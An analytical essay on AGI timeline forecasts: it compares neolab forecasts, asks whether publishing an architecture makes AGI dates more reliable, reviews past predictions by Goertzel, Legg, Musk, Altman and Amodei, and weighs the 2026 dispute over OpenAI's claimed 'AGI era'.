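| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 |

SSI comes first despite publishing almost nothing, mainly because of its money and chips. AMI comes last although LeCun published its design years ago. FutureSearch expects AMI to have a tenth of SSI's computing power and points out that a leaderboard for text models wouldn't measure how good a world model is. Ineffable's date is late for a similar reason. It rejects language models, so it may take a long time to build something that leaderboards can measure. Discovery Loop is late because FutureSearch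 expects it to use other companies' models for years. Reflection is hiring quickly and has already released a model, Beam, but Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index when fifth place required 54.

These forecasts are about who will catch up with the leaders, not when AGI will arrive. A neolab could reach the top five with an ordinary language model and make no progress on its original idea, or show that the idea works on a robot and not appear in the rankings at all. FutureSearch similarly says that its questions would barely reflect AMI's success.

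FutureSearch thinks that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has something serious, partly because of resources. Even Thinking Machines, with the most computing power of the six, would have about a tenth of what OpenAI is planning at its Stargate sites. The forecast also assumes that language models won't plateau, which LeCun disputes. Readers have little reason to wait for AMI unless they agree with him, in which case they should give these medians much less weight.

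### When results can stand in for the architecture

The best argument for ignoring architecture is that METR's trend has already held through several changes of method. Since 2019, companies have moved from small transformers to very large ones, adopted mixtures of experts, and trained models to reason at length. Someone who knew nothing about these changes would have forecast well by extending the line. The companies' inside knowledge doesn't seem to let them predict what their models will be able to do. Pachocki knows OpenAI's architecture and can't say what the next model will be capable of.

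The opposing argument is that a trend can depend on a method that is close to its limit, and the results won't show this until progress slows. Changes of method have altered the pace before. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason. A forecast that extended the slower trend from that date would have been 16 points too low after two years. A forecast that extends the faster trend could be too high if the gains from reasoning models run out.

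How soon they might run out depends on how companies divide their computing power. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training computation, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. If it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Reflection already uses more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their shares, which weakens forecasts that extend their recent pace. But the share is part of the training recipe, so a company could disclose it without describing its network.

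For trends, the first argument works well over a year or two, while the second becomes stronger over longer periods. Projecting to a one-month horizon requires fewer than four more doublings from METR's best estimate for Opus 4.6. Projecting to a system that can replace a company's research staff may require many more, as well as progress on judgment, where models do worse in METR's tests. Regularly published figures for perplexity, compute efficiency and the share of reinforcement learning would help outsiders notice that a method is reaching its limits before the scores flatten.

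Architecture matters least for milestone targets. If OpenAI's system completes an agreed set of research projects under outside supervision in March 2028, it has met the target regardless of its architecture. Before then, anyone estimating the chance of success would again have to extend trends in agents' success rates, and would need the same information about the recipe.

When a date depends on a new idea, there is no working system whose results outsiders could use in place of the design. Publishing the design tells them which results should change the estimate, though it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise, as LeCun's is about as broad as Sutskever's. If a robot learned to set its own sub-goals next year, LeCun's configurator would be much closer, and a date for his approach should become earlier. Sutskever hasn't published an equivalent list of parts, so most news about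 SSI, such as a funding round or chip order, gives outsiders little reason to change his date.

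## How earlier dated claims about AGI turned out

If publishing a design makes a company's date for AGI more reliable, companies that published designs should have made more accurate predictions than those that only gave dates. Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of the predicted dates have already passed.

### A database of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such dates. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, and if someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.

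Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about the predictions. They rejected the theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The theory that people always predict AI is about 20 years away fit the predictions better. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no better than the non-experts'.

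That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

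| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people most likely to have a design for AGI were therefore the most optimistic. This suggests that working on a design doesn't make people cautious, though it doesn't prove them wrong, since many of their dates hadn't passed. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who announce a date in public predict that AGI will arrive sooner than similar people who answer surveys do.

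The resemblance between failed predictions and the rest is weaker evidence than it looks. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date for AI was less than 22 years away, so the failed group necessarily excluded more cautious forecasts with later dates.

The paper's distinction between "grind" and "insight" has aged better than the rest of it. Grind is large but familiar work, and project managers can estimate fairly well how long it will take. Insight is much harder to predict, which is why nobody can say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, even though it is precisely stated. Armstrong and Sotala argue that a forecast based on growing computing power treats AI as grind, and that we should accept it only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed. A published design could help outsiders see which parts need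 only work and which still need a new idea.

### OpenCog, GoodAI and Vicarious

AI researchers have published plans with deadlines since the field began. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the 1956 Dartmouth conference among its five cases. The conference's organisers named problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement, and thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of them in a summer. Some of these problems took more than half a century.

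Ben Goertzel has been publishing designs and dates for AGI for longer than almost anyone. He released the code of OpenCog, the predecessor of Hyperon, in 2008 and described the design in a two-volume book in 2014. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and in 2009 he said seven years remained, according to The New Atlantis (2009). The singularity is the point at which AI reaches human intelligence and then passes it. OpenCog's website later carried a roadmap that set "Full-On Human Level AGI" as a milestone for 2019 to 2021.

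Neither happened. Goertzel's 2006 forecast was that it would take ten years "if we really tried", and he could fairly reply that OpenCog never had more than a tiny fraction of DeepMind's money. But nobody can check whether the world really tried, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

By 2018 Goertzel was expecting human-level AI in less than ten years, as Robitzski (2018), in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, reports. He thought "we already have the core algorithms that we need" and only had to connect them differently. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms he was forecasting grind, and his public design made that claim unusually easy to question. The developers have since rebuilt the system as Hyperon, and whether its methods help each other is still untested. (Goertzel also named 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and promised to delay AGI until then for the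 sake of the party. It was a joke and doesn't count.)

Futurism's *Matter of Time* reports that in 2024 he considered AGI in three to eight years "quite plausible", which means 2027 to 2032. Over 18 years, his predicted date has moved 11 to 16 years later, so it is getting closer, but slowly.

GoodAI is a Czech company that the video game developer Marek Rosa founded in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. In 2016 it published a framework that defined intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search for solutions to problems. GoodAI planned to teach a system simple skills first and let it build harder ones from them, with a roadmap of the abilities it would need. It deliberately left the implementation open, but *Badger*, a 2019 paper, proposed an architecture of many small agents that learn to communicate.

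Rosa's date had little to do with GoodAI's public roadmap. At a 2018 conference in Prague, he said that general AI could arrive "any day" and declined to predict a year. When asked for one anyway, he said ten years, because "anything can happen in ten years", Robitzski reports. That would be 2028. By 2024, GoodAI had released an assistant with a long-term memory that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a model whose architecture GoodAI couldn't see.

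Vicarious, a Californian company, had the strongest published result of the three. Its co-founder Dileep George had earlier helped found Numenta, where the Thousand Brains Project began. In 2017 the company described its Recursive Cortical Network in *Science* and released code for it. The network models an object's outline separately from its colour and texture, and builds the outline from smaller pieces that must join up. This lets it recognise a letter A after seeing very few examples, even if the letter is stretched or partly covered. It solved about two-thirds of the distorted-text puzzles in Google's reCAPTCHA, which websites used to keep out bots. On another test of reading text in images, it beat neural networks trained on 300 times as much data.

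Vicarious wanted to build human-level intelligence but doesn't appear to have publicly committed to a firm date. It moved into robotics for warehouses and factories. In 2022 Alphabet bought it for a reported $100 million, less than its investors had put in. The robotics business went to Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, and some of the researchers, including George, went to DeepMind. The design worked about as well as Vicarious had reported, but it did not become a general system, and readers could not have told from the paper whether it would.

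### Legg, Musk, Altman and Amodei

Shane Legg made the oldest of the forecasts that came without a design. In a December 2010 blog post, shortly after co-founding DeepMind, he forecast the arrival of human-level AGI as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. Such a distribution has a long tail of later dates. Legg has since described AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. In 2023 he repeated that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028, according to Futurism.

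He has said that he formed this view after reading Kurzweil, and that he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially. So it is the kind of forecast that Armstrong and Sotala distrust, and it doesn't include an account of how to build AGI. It is also too early to judge. If his curve starts at the date of the post, it gives a bit over a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2026, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, that would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

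But Legg made a second prediction in the same post, and its deadline has passed. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2018 nobody had one. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it couldn't hear. Legg was right about the direction, but his date was at least three years too early.

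Elon Musk has given the most dates. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. Grok 4 came out five years later, in July 2025, and Musk said it beat PhD students in every academic subject but sometimes lacked common sense. In April 2024 he defined AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years". That December he thought AI would probably exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. In January 2026, at Davos, he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027, which implied that it had not happened by the end of 2025.

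Musk's company has published the architecture of old Grok models, but he has never linked any of those architectures to a date for AGI. In 2022 he made a longer-range forecast, saying he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. That deadline has not passed, and he has revised this forecast less often than his shorter-range ones.

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he did not describe the method. In an interview with Bloomberg that month, he loosely defined AGI as a system that can do the work of very skilled people in important jobs. He thought it would probably arrive during the presidential term that ends in January 2029.

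Altman's January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is harder to check than the date. The claim would be right if OpenAI built AGI in 2028 by making its 2025 methods much larger, but wrong if it needed an algorithm that nobody there had thought of in January 2025, even if AGI arrived on time. To tell which had happened, outsiders would need to know both the 2025 methods and the ones that eventually produced AGI, so they can't check the claim while those designs are undisclosed.

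Altman also expected that in 2025 AI agents might start to "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Many software developers began handing work to agents that year, but it is much less clear that companies' output changed. In June 2025 he predicted that systems able to work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026. That prediction has held up, since OpenAI's models have solved open problems in mathematics.

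Dario Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI, which he defined by comparison with Nobel laureates, could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the American government a more definite estimate, saying it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. That period hasn't ended, but Anthropic acknowledged in September that Claude Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's own researchers, which makes late 2026 look unlikely.

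The dates for two of Amodei's shorter-term forecasts have passed. In August 2023 he thought that within two or three years an hour's conversation with a model could be like talking to a generally well-educated person. By August 2026 most users would probably have agreed that this was true. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That October he said this was true at Anthropic and some companies it works with, which is a much narrower claim than his forecast.

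### The dispute over the "AGI era"

In spring 2026 Greg Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). About five months later he launched GPT-6 Astra, saying "Welcome to the AGI era". If he was right, some of the open forecasts have already come true.

He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills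 improve*.

The company bases its case on Astra's ability to handle unfamiliar problems and work alone. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. These rules look a little like the symbolic programs Chollet wants to build into a system. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at 75 minutes each.

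ARC Prize, which had produced the most impressive of these results, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that. The games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike ordinary work. Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved. A defender of OpenAI could argue that the higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because a person would remember what they had just tried, but the lower score is fairer to rival models.

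The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch, which also weakened its case. One was the rate at which Astra makes things up, which went from 4.2% to 2.0% and back to 4.2%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The revisions don't affect ARC Prize's own measurements.

OpenAI's charter compares systems with people at economically valuable work, so puzzle results can't settle whether a system meets its standard. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of business workflows that run across several applications. It left most of the workflows unfinished, but without a human score on the same workflows, the result doesn't show whether Astra outperforms people. Live Science also reports that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier position on GDPval-AA v2, a test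 of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. If Astra met the charter's standard, that test should have shown an improvement.

The research firm Artificial Analysis at first gave Astra 61 on its combined index, the same as Sol and below two competitors. Days later the firm changed what the index counted, which moved Astra into a tie for first place with Claude Fable 5.1.

Other critics objected to the term. When Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced on social media that "AGI has arrived", Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. Marcus said Astra met only one or two of his own ten criteria, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old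 can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes both, along with Altman, who had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Critics have also been inconsistent about what counts as AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which includes its own tests, but judged Astra by ten requirements from a bet he had made. Forrester thinks several of these requirements are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Running Astra through the tests in *A Definition of AGI* would have been a better reply than either side gave.

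The sceptics have the stronger case under the charter's wording, since OpenAI has shown that Astra is very good at many things but not that it outperforms people at most paid work. Brockman's claim also had no enforceable consequences, because the Microsoft contract no longer contained the AGI clause.

### Comparing the two groups

The table leaves out the shorter forecasts about code and conversation. "Open" means the date hasn't passed. The outcomes are based on the assumption that Astra is not AGI.

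| Forecast | Design published? | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel, 2006 | In part | Singularity in ten years, "if we really tried" | Didn't happen; condition can't be checked |
| OpenCog's roadmap | Yes | Human-level AGI in 2019–2021 | Missed |
| Goertzel, 2018 | Yes | Less than ten years | Open until 2028 |
| Goertzel, 2024 | Yes | Three to eight years | Open until 2032 |
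| GoodAI (Rosa), 2018 | Framework only | Ten years, as a guess | Open until 2028 |
| Vicarious | Yes, in 2017 | No firm date | Sold in 2022 |
| Legg, 2010 | No | Proto-AGI within eight years | At least three years late |
| Legg, 2010 | No | Human-level AGI around 2028 | Open |
| Musk, 2020 | No | Vastly smarter than people within five years | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | Old models only | Smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
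| Musk, 2026 | Old models only | The same by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| Altman, 2025 | No | AGI by January 2029 | Open |
| Amodei and Anthropic, 2024–2025 | No | Powerful AI in 2026 or early 2027 | Open |

Every forecast date for AGI itself that has passed was too early, whether or not the forecaster had published a design. There are too few of these forecasts to show whether publishing a design makes a date more accurate. Suppose it doubled the chance that a date is right, from 10% to 20%. Two forecasts with published designs would still both miss 64% of the time, compared with 81% if publishing made no difference, so two misses would be only weak evidence that it makes none.

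The choice of cases makes this worse, because the cases come from people whose forecasts became famous. A small project that published a design, named a year and quietly closed would be easy to overlook. Several rows also come from the same person, so those forecasts are not independent.

The groups differ far more in what they built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made large, measurable progress while disclosing less and less, whereas OpenCog, GoodAI and Vicarious have achieved far less. But the closed companies also had thousands of times more computing power. Their models descend from the transformer, which Google published in full, and both DeepMind and OpenAI did much of their early work in the open. The open projects mostly used other methods, so they might have done just as badly if they had kept their work secret.

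If Astra is accepted as AGI, Goertzel's 2018 forecast of less than ten years would be right, but because of OpenAI's architecture and not his own. The correct date wouldn't show that the design published alongside it works. Musk's date of 2025 would be off by only nine months.

Comparing one company's forecasts from before and after it stopped publishing would be more informative, ideally with little change in its staff and funding. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but when it still described its best models in full, its official position was that the timeline to AGI was uncertain.
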